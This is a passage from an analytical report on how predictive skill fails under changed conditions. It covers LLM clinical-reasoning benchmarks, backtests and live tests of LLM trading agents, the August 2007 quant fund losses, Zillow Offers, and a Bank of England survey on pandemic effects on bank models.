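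Liam McCoy and colleagues gave language models 750 such questions from ten sets used in different countries. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compares four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The published version in *NEJM AI* (2025) covers ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, o3 scored highest with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%, o1-preview with 58.2%, DeepSeek-R1 with 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 52.1%. Models matched or beat students on several sets but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

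The models often rated a new fact as making a diagnosis far more or far less likely when the experts thought it changed little or nothing, and reasoning models did this most. This seems to be the opposite of the error in MedEinst, where models often kept a diagnosis after the decisive detail had changed. A model that misjudges how much a fact should affect a diagnosis can make both errors. However, a script concordance test measures only agreement with experts, and does not check their opinions against what happened to patients.

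### How far the results conflict

The two studies from January 2026 seem to contradict each other most directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as physicians on mARC, yet it had the second-highest trap rate in MedEinst. Much of this difference may arise because the tests require different kinds of reasoning. In many mARC questions, the unusual fact is conclusive. For example, a patient without a brain cannot have a brain bleed. A model that checks every option for contradictions will find the right one. In MedEinst, the changed detail only makes one disease more likely than another, so the model has to weigh it against the rest of the case. Reasoning step by step may help more with finding contradictions than with weighing evidence. The script concordance results fit this explanation, since some reasoning models did worse on that test than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

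The two studies also disagree partly because they judged models against different standards. Shidara and colleagues compared them with physicians, who made many mistakes of their own, while Chen and colleagues used official answers that no physician had tried to reach independently. If doctors took the MedEinst test and half also repeated the old diagnosis, the two studies would agree.

Stronger models usually gave more correct answers on the altered cases, even when they also made the mistake that the researchers were looking for. This would be surprising if better training generally produced harmful habits. One exception is Baichuan-M2-32B, a model specialized for medicine. It got 45% of the original MedEinst cases right, compared with 40% for the general-purpose Qwen3-32B, but only 7% of the complete pairs, compared with 12%. Its medical training may have taught it patterns that it then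 followed too rigidly, although the two models also differ in other ways.

All the models in these altered-case tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current systems. Later studies cover newer models but do not use altered pairs. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a test of 21 models on 29 cases that revealed information in stages. The models were better at naming the final diagnosis than at listing the possibilities early on. They included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, according to *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*. In mid-2026, the research group HealthRex tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and others on 100 tasks based on patient records, and clinical reasoning was the largest source of failures for every model. In November 2026, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, including several of the researchers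 behind mARC, published a new benchmark in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Researchers can generate new questions for each test, which makes it much harder for a model to score well by remembering old ones.

### From exam questions to patients

A model can fail altered exam questions and still do well on real cases. One example is o1, which proposed putting a blood-pressure cuff on a boy's forehead. A study in *Science* tested a version of it on 76 real emergency cases, using only the written records. The medical reference service epocrates reports that at triage, when physicians know least about a patient, the model reached the right diagnosis in 67.1% of cases and physicians in 50.0% to 55.3%. The reviewers who scored the diagnoses did not know which came from the model, as Narang (2026) explains in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical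 Decision-Making?*.

The physicians' results on mARC support the same conclusion. They got a third of the questions wrong, but that doesn't mean they mistreat a third of their patients, because a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, order a scan and reconsider when the result arrives. In the chest-pain case, imaging would usually distinguish a collapsed lung from a clot, so a wrong first guess might cause a delay without leading to the wrong treatment.

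Good exam results can overstate how well a model would do with patients. Harvard Medical School reported in January 2025 that four older models did well on exam-style questions but worse when they had to get the same kind of information by talking to a patient. In an exam question, the relevant facts are already picked out, sometimes including one that gives the answer away.

The effect of a weakness on unusual cases also depends on how common those cases are. Suppose a model gets 50% of unusual cases right and doctors get 66%, roughly as in the first mARC study, but the model is one percentage point more accurate than doctors on ordinary cases. If 50 of every 10,000 patients are unusual cases, the model makes eight more mistakes than doctors on those patients and about 100 fewer on the rest. If a new disease raised the number of unusual cases to 2,000, the model would make 320 more mistakes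 on them and only 80 fewer on the rest. In this example, doctors make fewer mistakes overall once unusual cases exceed about 6% of the total.

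## Tests of trading agents on periods they have not seen

*Trading agents* are programs that give a language model prices and news and carry out the trades it chooses. Language models have read about much of market history, which can inflate their results on past periods, and researchers can't create new market history the way they can write new clinical cases. Researchers therefore also test agents on periods after the model's training cutoff. An agent may do worse in those periods because the market changed and a real skill stopped working, or because it never had the skill.

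### Backtests, the Sharpe ratio and alpha

A *backtest* runs a trading strategy on past prices and calculates what it would have earned. Along with the total return, researchers usually report the *Sharpe ratio*, which measures return relative to risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns

The risk-free return is what an investor gets from safe assets such as short-term government debt. If safe assets pay 4% a year, a strategy that averages 12% with a standard deviation of 16% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. A strategy that averages 8% with a standard deviation of 4% has a ratio of 1, because its returns are much steadier.

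A strategy's return and Sharpe ratio do not show whether it chose good stocks. Suppose the market rises 20% in a year. An agent that keeps half its money in an index fund and half in safe assets at 4% earns 12% without picking any stocks. Its *beta*, or exposure to the market, is 0.5. Analysts estimate beta by comparing an agent's daily returns with the market's, and they estimate exposure to styles, such as growth stocks or recent winners, in the same way. *Alpha* is the part of the return that these exposures do not explain. If the agent had earned 15% with the same exposures, its alpha would be 3%. Alpha can come from luck as well as skill, so it is evidence of skill only if it is large compared with its margin of error.

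### Five agents before and after the cutoff

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded NASDAQ-100 stocks in the middle two quarters of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024. The market rose 13.79% in the first period and 13.35% in the second. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower after the training cutoff, and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

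Li and colleagues then looked for signs that language models had memorized past market data. They asked three models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 questions about the market between January 2022 and June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on 15 March 2022. Average accuracy ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on how shares had reacted to particular events.

The researchers also altered the agents' inputs at 30 important moments for each of ten stocks, for example by removing earnings reports or replacing real prices with random sequences. Between 69% and 82% of an agent's predictions stayed the same, which the researchers take as proof that the agents were repeating memorized information.

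The recall test shows that the models knew many of the answers, but not that the agents used them. The altered inputs don't show this either, because an agent that nearly always recommends buying would also give the same answer before and after a change. Altering inputs from after the cutoff would have been a useful check. If the agents had ignored those changes just as often, memory could not have been the reason.

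### Other explanations for the fall

A change in the market could explain part of the fall. Two periods with the same total return can differ in how much prices swing and in which stocks rise, and both affect an agent's Sharpe ratio. Li and colleagues also did not separate market exposure from stock picking. An agent that kept more cash in 2024 would have earned less even if it chose stocks equally well.

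Half a year is also a short test. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found that even for runs of about a year, the 95% interval around a typical Sharpe ratio was 3.9 units wide. All five agents in *Profit Mirage* did worse after the cutoff, but they used the same model in the same two periods, so this is weaker evidence than five independent tests.

A model's knowledge also goes out of date. In late 2024, GPT-4o's information about companies was about a year old, which could have hurt its trading even if it had never memorized a price. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that the effect of outdated knowledge can look just like the effect of memorization. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose answers became known only after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five still did significantly better on earlier questions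 than on later ones.

Zhang and Stadie also proved that scores alone cannot separate these causes. Suppose a model's average error on old questions is 0.15. Without memorized answers, its error might also have been 0.15, or it might have been 0.25, in which case memorization lowered it by 0.10. Testing the model on more questions of the same kind would not show which is right.

Even a vague memory of an event can greatly improve a model's forecast score. Suppose a model with no memory of an event would give it a 40% chance, and the event happened. The squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. If a vague memory raises the forecast to 70%, halfway to 100%, the squared error falls to 0.3² = 0.09, a quarter as large.

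One way to separate the causes is to examine performance around the cutoff date, because knowledge goes out of date gradually while memorized answers stop abruptly. Zhang and Stadie found an abrupt change in GPT-5.5's performance at its December 2025 cutoff. When they compared each model with a similar one, they found no significant leakage in five models whose raw scores had suggested it, although this test could have missed small effects. Their tests used general forecasting questions rather than trades, but the same causes are hard to separate in *Profit Mirage*. Its two periods are three years apart, so it cannot show whether performance changed abruptly at the cutoff.

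### A headline published five minutes after the close

*Look-ahead leakage* occurs when information from the future influences a decision in a backtest. It can come from a model's memory or from careless handling of news.

US stock exchanges normally close at 16:00 New York time, and companies often publish their results soon afterwards. If researchers match news to prices by date alone, a headline from 16:05 is paired with that day's 16:00 price. The strategy can then buy at a price set before the news came out.

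Suppose a share closes at $100 and the company announces excellent results at 16:05. The share opens at $104 the next morning and ends that day at $103.90. The backtest buys at $100 and records a gain of 3.9%. An investor who read the headline and bought at the next opening would pay $104 and lose 0.1%.

Wang measured this effect on data from 2026 using a simple rule of buying a share after good earnings news or a raised forecast and betting against it after bad news. He tested the rule once with news matched by date and once with each headline released at its actual publication time. The table gives the average result per trade in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

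| | News matched by date, trades at the close | News by publication time, trades at the next opening |
|---|---|---|
| All trades | +32.0 | −6.7 |
| Headlines published after the close | +103.0 | −8.3 |

All of the rule's profit came from the 178 headlines published after the close, which it could not have traded on at the prices used in the backtest.

The choice of stocks can also leak information about the future. Wang's benchmark uses 56 of today's largest US companies. Held in equal amounts, they gained 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. An investor in 2020 could not have known which companies would still be among the largest in 2026.

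### Six models in three markets

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, shows agents each headline only after its publication time and fills their orders at the next market opening. Six small and mid-size models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta traded 56 stocks in three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rally from January to November 2026. Each agent started with $100,000, made decisions after every fifth trading day and could hold up to ten stocks. In "blind" runs, the prompts hid company names and dates. The table shows average returns in those runs for three of the models.

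| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPY | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.9% | −3.7% | +7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +13.7% | −8.4% | +6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +25.4% | +0.4% | +8.1% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |

The agents' smaller losses in 2022 mostly reflect caution rather than skill, since on average they held only 44% of their money in stocks that year. Their timing in the 2020 crash was poor. They had 69% in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

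None of the 91 runs, blind or named, had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, market and style exposure made up 78% of the return, with losses counted as positive amounts. For example, if market exposure adds 6 points, exposure to growth stocks subtracts 1 and poor stock picking subtracts 2, then exposure accounts for 7 of the 9 points.

Some skill could easily go undetected in a single run, because only an alpha of about 14% a year would have stood out from chance. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a plausible range from −4.7% to +0.1%, so the agents probably had little or no general ability to pick stocks. Wang also compared each trade with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector. On average, the agents' runs ranked at the 54th percentile of these random alternatives, where 50 would mean no skill.

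The agents' use of news did not help either. The models that traded actively tended to buy stocks with positive headlines. But when Wang removed the headlines for two of the models, or gave them headlines about the wrong companies, those models' returns did not measurably change.

### Remembering prices without profiting from them

GPT-5.6 Luna had memorized past stock moves. Wang asked it, without providing any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance.

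This memory did not make Luna a better trader. When Wang asked it to forecast price moves from the same data with and without company names and dates, its forecasts were no better with them. In the trading runs with real names, its stock picking was no better in 2020 and 2022, before its cutoff, than in 2026, which was mostly after it. Its alpha averaged −1.7% a year in 2020, −0.2% in 2022 and +0.6% in 2026.

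This makes it harder to attribute the whole fall reported in *Profit Mirage* to memory, though the two studies used different models and agents. The effect of memory also seems to depend on the task. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on both sides. In one study, a model reading company earnings calls from 2019 named COVID-19 as a risk, which no one could have known about at the time. Telling the model to ignore later events did not help.

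In other studies, researchers avoided look-ahead bias by training a separate model for each year, using only text published by then. Tests with one such model, ChronoBERT, found that the bias was modest in predictions of the next day's returns from news. Another, ChronoGPT-Instruct, produced a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two models without this restriction. At least 54% to 62% of the unrestricted models' Sharpe ratios was therefore not due to look-ahead bias.

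Ren and colleagues also describe how GPT-3.5's ratings of headlines led to better returns when researchers removed the company names, even for the period covered by its training data. The model's general knowledge of the companies apparently hurt its ratings more than any memory of later prices helped them, which resembles a misapplied skill.

Predictions can be better than chance and still too weak to make money. Luna's ratings of headlines had a statistically significant rank correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns. But the top-rated stocks changed so often that a cost of 2.7 basis points for each purchase or sale would have erased the gain. This fits Kahneman and Klein's argument that share prices already reflect most public information.

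### Larger models

Stronger models might pick stocks better than the ones Wang tested. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on KTD-Fin, a benchmark of large Chinese stocks, from January 2024 to April 2026. The agents saw only prices and trading volumes, with all company names and dates hidden. To check the disguise, the researchers asked ten models to identify the stocks and dates from the data, and the best succeeded in 1.5% of cases.

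For five of the agents, the table shows how many percentage points of the average return came from market and style exposure and how many came from the choice of individual stocks.

| Model | Market and style | Stock choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.6 | +0.2 | +51.8 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +71.0 | −0.7 | +70.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +51.8 | −14.9 | +36.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +61.9 | −38.5 | +23.4 |
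| Kimi K2.6 | +54.1 | −77.8 | −23.7 |

Several models earned more than the Chinese index, which rose 36.9%, but not by choosing good stocks. Nine of the ten lost money through their stock choices, and Opus 4.7 roughly broke even. The models differed widely, so a stronger model may avoid bad choices without being able to make profitable ones.

Zhu and colleagues also compared runs of a smaller model, Step-3.5-Flash, with real and hidden names. With names visible, the model's stated reasons for buying the distiller Kweichow Moutai included the company's position as a "liquor leader", although nothing in the inputs described the company's business. With names hidden, the stated reasons included only price patterns. The median return was −2.1% with real names and dates and −1.8% without them, so in this test, too, memory changed the model's explanations more than its returns.

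### Live trading records

Live trading removes look-ahead leakage, because a model can't have been trained on prices that don't exist yet. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, report on agents that their company ran on two cryptocurrency platforms. On one, users put real money into 3,505 accounts, each traded by an agent running on a Qwen model. After 21 days, the median account had lost about half its value, and 16% of accounts had made a profit. The agents were trading highly speculative tokens and paid a 2.3% fee on every trade, so these losses are weak evidence about the agents' judgement.

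On the other platform, which opened in June 2026, agents traded mostly with simulated money at live prices. Over four days in August, 41% of their completed trades made a profit, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The agents bet on rising prices more often than the humans did, so a falling market could explain part of that gap. By late July, the agents had already lost $217,000 in total, and they would have lost $148,000 even without fees.

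These agents did not adjust to changing conditions. Their median position was five times the money put up for it in both the calmest and the most volatile markets. As volatility rose, the share of positions that were forcibly closed increased from 0.7% to 4.3%. A risk setting chosen by the user strongly influenced these positions, so the language model was not solely responsible. This is a capability failure, but it does not show a lost skill, because nothing suggests that the agents had ever managed volatility well.

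Barton and colleagues also gave Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen 3.7 models the same 416 recorded situations from the simulated platform. They found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, although Fable cost about 25 times as much to run as the cheaper Qwen model. The replay covered seven days, so it does not show how the models would have done over a longer period.

### Skill has to come first

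To show that an agent has lost a skill, researchers need good evidence that it once had that skill, which published backtests rarely provide. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since 2022. None fully documented when each piece of information became available, what the model might have remembered, or trading costs. Of the 16 studies for which memory was relevant, 11 reported nothing about it. The reviewers chose the studies to cover different designs, so these counts are not estimates for the whole field. Incomplete reporting doesn't prove that a result is wrong.

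Xu and colleagues also note that the developers of FinMem, one of the five agents in *Profit Mirage*, chose its risk setting because that setting had earned the most during the test. The *deflated Sharpe ratio* corrects for this kind of selection by testing whether the best result is better than luck alone would produce. If the Sharpe ratios of 100 worthless strategies have a standard deviation of 1, the highest will be about 2.5 on average.

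In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) applied this correction and other tests to strategies that two language models had found in searches of up to 100 candidates. None of the strategies passed the full evaluation. However, a strategy that Gencay had deliberately given future information had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed the statistical tests. Correcting for luck does not detect leakage, so researchers have to check for both.

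When an agent has an excellent backtest but does poorly after its training cutoff, the best explanation is usually that it never had the skill the backtest suggested. Backtests are weak evidence of ability, and agents have shown little or no stock-picking skill in better-controlled tests. A convincing example of lost skill would be an agent that earned more than its market and style exposure could explain, during a period the model could not have seen, and then did worse in a later one. Quantitative funds that made real profits for years before a sudden loss are closer to such an example than any language-model agent tested so far.

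Some agents can, however, build statistical models with predictive skill. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) gave agents disguised data on futures, which are contracts to trade something at a set price on a later date. The agents ran on four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and had to build a statistical model that ranked the contracts by their later returns. In 98% of valid runs, the statistical model ranked the contracts better than chance in all four test years.

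In the practice year before those four, 96% of the models had done worse than chance. Patterns from the training data had apparently reversed for a year and then returned. The models recovered when the old conditions came back, which, together with the worse-than-chance results, matches the signs of a misapplied skill. All the runs share one market history, so they show only a single reversal, but the evidence that the models had skill before and after it is much stronger than the evidence for the agents in *Profit Mirage*.

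In related experiments with virtual money, Opus 5.5 agents earned an average of 20.2%, compared with 11.1% for Kimi K3 and 2.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the agents beat the researchers' benchmark model, which earned 28.2%. Eight agents reacted to the bad practice year by reversing their models' predictions before betting. They lost money on 24 of the 25 bets they made this way, while only 16 of the other 714 bets lost money.

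## Financial case histories and surveys of banks

Quantitative hedge funds, which use computer rules to choose trades, were betting on statistical patterns long before anyone built a trading agent. In August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable of these funds suddenly lost money. According to press reports the following week, they had lost between 5% and 30% since the start of the month.

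### A simulated fund in August 2007

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated the week with a simple strategy that was already public. Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. To sell a share short is to borrow it and sell it, hoping to buy it back for less. The size of each position is

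weight of stock i = −(yesterday's return on i − yesterday's average return) / N

where N is the number of stocks. A positive weight is a purchase and a negative one a short sale. The two sides are equal in value, so a rise or fall in the whole market largely cancels out. Suppose a fund with $100 of capital buys $100 of yesterday's losers and sells short $100 of yesterday's winners. If the losers then rise by 1% and the winners fall by 1%, the fund makes $2, a return of 2%.

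A share's price often falls because someone is in a hurry to sell, and it recovers when the selling stops. The strategy buys during the selling and profits from the recovery. It loses money when the selling lasts for days, because it keeps buying shares that continue to fall. Before trading costs, its average daily return was positive in every year from 1995 to 2007.

Khandani and Lo also calculated what a fund with $8 of positions for every dollar of its own capital would have earned.

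| August 2007 | Strategy | Strategy with 8:1 leverage | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

The losses began while the stock market was rising. Over three days the strategy lost 6.85%, or 7.6 standard deviations based on its 2006 record. Friday's rebound recovered most of this, and without leverage the strategy lost only 0.43% for the week.

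For a fund with leverage, the outcome depended on whether it still held its positions on Friday. The daily returns of a fund that kept them all add up to a loss of 1.7% for the week. The loss was about 14% for a fund that halved its positions on Thursday evening and 25% for one that closed them. Many managers had little choice but to reduce their positions, because they had reached their lenders' limits.

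### How the funds changed their own market

Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had to sell a portfolio of this kind quickly. Losses on mortgage investments may have forced it to raise cash, and shares are easy to sell. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and closing its short positions raised the prices of shares that those funds had sold short. The other funds lost money on both sides and cut their own positions by making the same trades, which moved prices further. Once the selling stopped, prices quickly reversed.

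The funds had made themselves vulnerable to this over several years. Their profits attracted imitators, and by the start of 2007 the equity funds in one industry database held over $160 billion. As funds put more money into trading the same price patterns, the simulated strategy's average return fell from 0.57% a day in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006. A fund that used 2:1 leverage in 1998 would have needed nearly 8:1 to earn the same return in 2006. Buying stocks that have fallen and selling stocks that have risen also dampens price swings, so the funds' own trading helped make the market look calm, which made heavy borrowing look safe.

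The evidence for a forced sale is indirect, and Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative. The quick rebound suggests a forced sale, because bad news about the companies would have lowered their prices for longer. Losses were also heavy on shares of mid-sized companies, which suit such funds because the largest companies offer little profit and the smallest are hard to trade in bulk. In August 1998, when Russia's default caused a crisis among bond funds, the same strategy lost little, which fits the idea that there were fewer such stock funds then and that they had borrowed less.

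In a follow-up study, Khandani and Lo (2011) simulated a high-frequency strategy that lost heavily in the same week but made money before and after. In the working-paper version, they date the start of the selling earlier than in the first study, with funds reducing their positions through July and a sustained sell-off on the morning of Monday 6 August. They also report that from 8 August, traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew some of their money, which left fewer buyers.

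By the tests used for medical models, the simulated strategy misapplied a skill for three days. It did far worse than holding cash, which takes no skill, and recovered when the selling ended. A loss this large is unlikely to be ordinary bad luck, though any risky strategy will sometimes do worse than cash. This was concept drift, because the probability that a share which fell yesterday would rise today had changed. The users of the method caused this change themselves, whereas in medicine the number of hospitals using a risk model doesn't affect a laboratory kit's readings.

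A loss of this kind is weak evidence about whether a fund's forecasts were good. Khandani and Lo imagine several funds that buy every stock with an odd identification number and sell short every stock with an even one. The rule has no predictive value, but if one large fund closes its positions quickly, all the others lose money. A fund with an excellent rule would lose money in the same way if enough others were using it.

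The funds' estimates of risk are easier to fault. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer described moves of 25 standard deviations on several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, even one such day would be practically impossible, so either the distribution or the estimate of its spread was wrong. Khandani and Lo conclude that the models may have failed by treating risk as outside the funds' control. Past prices could not have revealed the danger because they included no earlier sell-off of this kind.

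Most of these funds used statistical rules, not AI in the modern sense, and the simulated strategy is a fixed formula that does not learn. The events of August 2007 are therefore evidence about what happens when many traders act on the same signals, not about whether neural networks are more or less fragile than simpler methods.

### Why trading firms disclose little

Khandani and Lo point out that people in the industry already knew what had happened but were not free to disclose it. A fund's method is a trade secret. If a fund published a profitable rule, rivals would use it too, and the profits would shrink as they did for the simulated strategy. Publishing its positions during a crisis could be worse, because other traders could sell the same shares first and buy them back after the fund had been forced to sell.

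Researchers therefore work from public prices, press reports and databases to which funds report voluntarily. They can see that a fund lost money, but not what its model predicted or whether a manager overruled the model. If a fund drops a failing model without announcing it, there is no public record. Listed companies have to explain large losses to their shareholders, which is one reason the best-known financial example of a failed forecasting model comes from a listed company, a property website.

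### Zillow Offers

Zillow, which runs a US home-search website, also bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them through a service called Zillow Offers. On the company's third-quarter 2021 earnings call, chief executive Rich Barton said the business depended on forecasting home prices accurately three to six months ahead. Zillow had used historical data and simulations to test whether it could do this.

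Zillow aimed to earn a steady margin on each home, within two percentage points of breaking even. Instead, the margin was 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021, and the company expected −5% to −7% in the fourth. On a $400,000 home, that is a change from a gain of about $23,000 to a loss of $20,000 to $28,000.

In November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had already agreed to buy. Barton said Zillow was closing the service because home prices had proved far less predictable than the company had anticipated.

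He counted errors in both directions, so the profitable second quarter was also a forecasting failure: Zillow gained because prices rose faster than it had expected. This weakens the idea that a good model broke down in the autumn. Zillow's tests on historical data may have shown a skill at forecasting prices several months ahead that the model never had, much like the backtests of trading agents. But the pandemic had also frozen the housing market and then sent prices up at an unprecedented rate, so the model may instead have had real skill and lost it.

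Zillow also based the write-down on a forecast of selling prices. In its February 2022 shareholder letter, the company reported that it was selling its remaining homes faster and on better terms than it had expected, so the forecasts behind the November announcement were evidently too pessimistic.

**Sellers' private information.** Owners know about problems that a pricing model may miss, such as a damp basement or noise from next door, and they can refuse a low offer. Barton said that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. Suppose a third of a company's offers are 5% too high, a third are right and a third are 5% too low, and owners accept 20% of the high offers, 8% of the right ones and 2% of the low ones. The company then buys from 10% of the owners and overpays by an average of 3% on those homes, even though its offers are right on average.

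Sellers also had this advantage in the profitable second quarter, so it cannot explain the reversal alone. But it can make a forecasting error more expensive. When offers are generally too high, more owners accept them, so the company buys the most homes when it is overpaying the most. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The purchases are consistent with this explanation, but also with a deliberate decision to buy more.

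**Prices set by managers.** Investors who sued Zillow allege that managers chose to raise the prices its algorithm set for homes. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, sets out their claims that Zillow had fallen behind competing home buyers by early 2021 and started "Project Ketchup" to catch up. Until then, its offers had combined the algorithm's price with pricing analysts' judgement. Under the project, purchasing managers allegedly raised the algorithm's price by as much as 7%. The investors' complaint, published by their law firm Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check, claims that managers had decided the model was pricing homes too low and causing the company to miss its purchase targets.

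An increase of 7% would account for the whole expected loss of 5% to 7% per home, but 7% is the alleged maximum, and the average increase may have been smaller. Even if the allegation is true, the model may also have failed. If it really was pricing homes too low in a fast-rising market, managers had a reason to raise its prices, and those increases would have become expensive once price growth slowed.

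No court has decided whether the investors' claims are true. The court refused to dismiss most of the case in 2022 and let the investors sue as a group in 2024. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027. Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow's SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026) reports that Zillow has asked the US Supreme Court to review the decision on group status.

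**Too few renovators.** Zillow's finance chief, Allen Parker, told investors that the company had overestimated how quickly it could expand and that renovation workers were scarce across the industry. Homes waited longer for repairs, which raised costs and meant Zillow had to forecast further ahead. The shortage explains why third-quarter revenue from homes was $1.2 billion rather than the roughly $1.45 billion Zillow had expected. It does not explain the write-down well, since Zillow attributed that to the prices it had paid. The shortage may also have been partly connected to pricing policy. A summary of the lawsuit on the legal site Midpage includes an allegation that Project Ketchup cut payments to contractors, some of whom then refused the work.

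Zillow and the investors who accused it both have an interest in how its losses are explained. The company could blame an unpredictable market, while the investors have to show that managers misled them. Zillow certainly paid more for thousands of homes than it later expected to receive. It is unclear how much of the excess came from the algorithm, because Zillow has not published the algorithm's original prices alongside its offers and the eventual sale prices. Without those figures, the case is weak evidence about how AI models fail, although it is good evidence that a company can bet too much on a forecast.

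### What the Bank of England asked banks

A survey can reach firms that would not publish their own failures. In August 2020, the Bank of England asked banks and insurers how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning and data science. It received 32 replies but excluded the six from insurers because they were too few to be representative. The published results therefore cover 26 banks, which held around 88% of UK bank assets.

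About 35% of these banks, or about nine, reported that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their models, according to *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020). About two banks, or 8%, reported an improvement, according to *How Has the Covid-19 Crisis Impacted the Use of Machine Learning* (Bholat, Thew and Gharbawi, 2021).

The question covered the "opportunities and challenges" that COVID-19 had created for the banks' existing machine-learning and other data-science applications. Model performance was one item on a list that also included funding, staffing and problems with data supply. Banks rated each effect on a scale from large negative to large positive. They did not have to define performance or give measurements.

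The answers also do not show which models got worse. The survey's questions about particular uses, such as lending, fraud detection and algorithmic trading, covered only the banks' investment plans. A bank whose credit model had become useless and one whose customer-service program was slightly less accurate could both have reported a negative effect. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) acknowledges that the figures do not show how large the effects were, beyond "small" or "large", or how they affected the banks' finances.

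The questionnaire did not ask for causes, so the Bank's explanations for the decline are interpretations. Bholat and colleagues think that rising unemployment and pauses in mortgage payments forced banks to recalibrate their models. They note that traditional models needed recalibrating too, so the survey is not evidence that machine learning did worse than the simpler methods it had replaced. Half of the banks considered machine learning more important for their future than they had before the pandemic, and none considered it less important.

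### Payment holidays and missing defaults

A bank that carefully measured its credit model's performance in 2020 could still have reached the wrong conclusion, because government support changed the records of who had defaulted. In the United States, for example, a law passed in March 2020 required lenders that agreed to pause payments for borrowers who were up to date to keep reporting them as up to date.

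Suppose a model predicts that 40 of 1,000 borrowers will default, and a recession leaves 60 of them unable to pay. If 45 of the 60 take a payment holiday, the bank records only 15 defaults.

| | Defaults | Ratio to the 40 predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the payment holiday | 15 | 0.38 |
| Borrowers unable to pay | 60 | 1.5 |

The bank would conclude from its records that the model greatly exaggerates risk. If it recalibrated the model to match those records, it would cut the predicted risks by more than half when, given the borrowers' finances, it should have raised them by half. The model could also appear to have become worse at ranking borrowers. If the borrowers in the most trouble are the most likely to ask for a pause, the model will have assigned high risks to many people who look reliable in the records.

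The figure of 60 is not simply correct either, because a pause gives some borrowers time to find work, and they never default. Payment holidays therefore make it hard to evaluate a credit model, much as treatment makes it hard to evaluate a sepsis alert. To judge the model, a bank would have to follow borrowers for some time after the support ended and analyse those who took a pause separately.

Emergency loans changed the mix of borrowers. Under the UK's Bounce Back Loan Scheme, the government guaranteed each loan in full, and banks lent to businesses without assessing whether they could repay. Businesses made more than 1.6 million applications between March and October 2020. The training data for a model built on customers who had passed a credit check would have contained few examples similar to many of these borrowers, and Bholat and colleagues report that banks were using machine learning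 to find the riskier loans among them. Because nobody had screened the applicants, a bank could also see how businesses it would normally have rejected repaid their loans, although some may have behaved differently because the government was covering the risk.

The pandemic created a different problem for fraud models. A customer who stops visiting shops and starts buying everything online can look like the victim of a stolen card number. A model that had learned to treat a sudden burst of online purchases as suspicious would then block more honest payments, which would be a misapplied skill. Banks can often detect this sooner than a bad credit model, because customers complain when their cards stop working. The Bank's survey doesn't report the accuracy of fraud models separately, so it can't show how often this happened.

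### Scenarios in which similar models fail together

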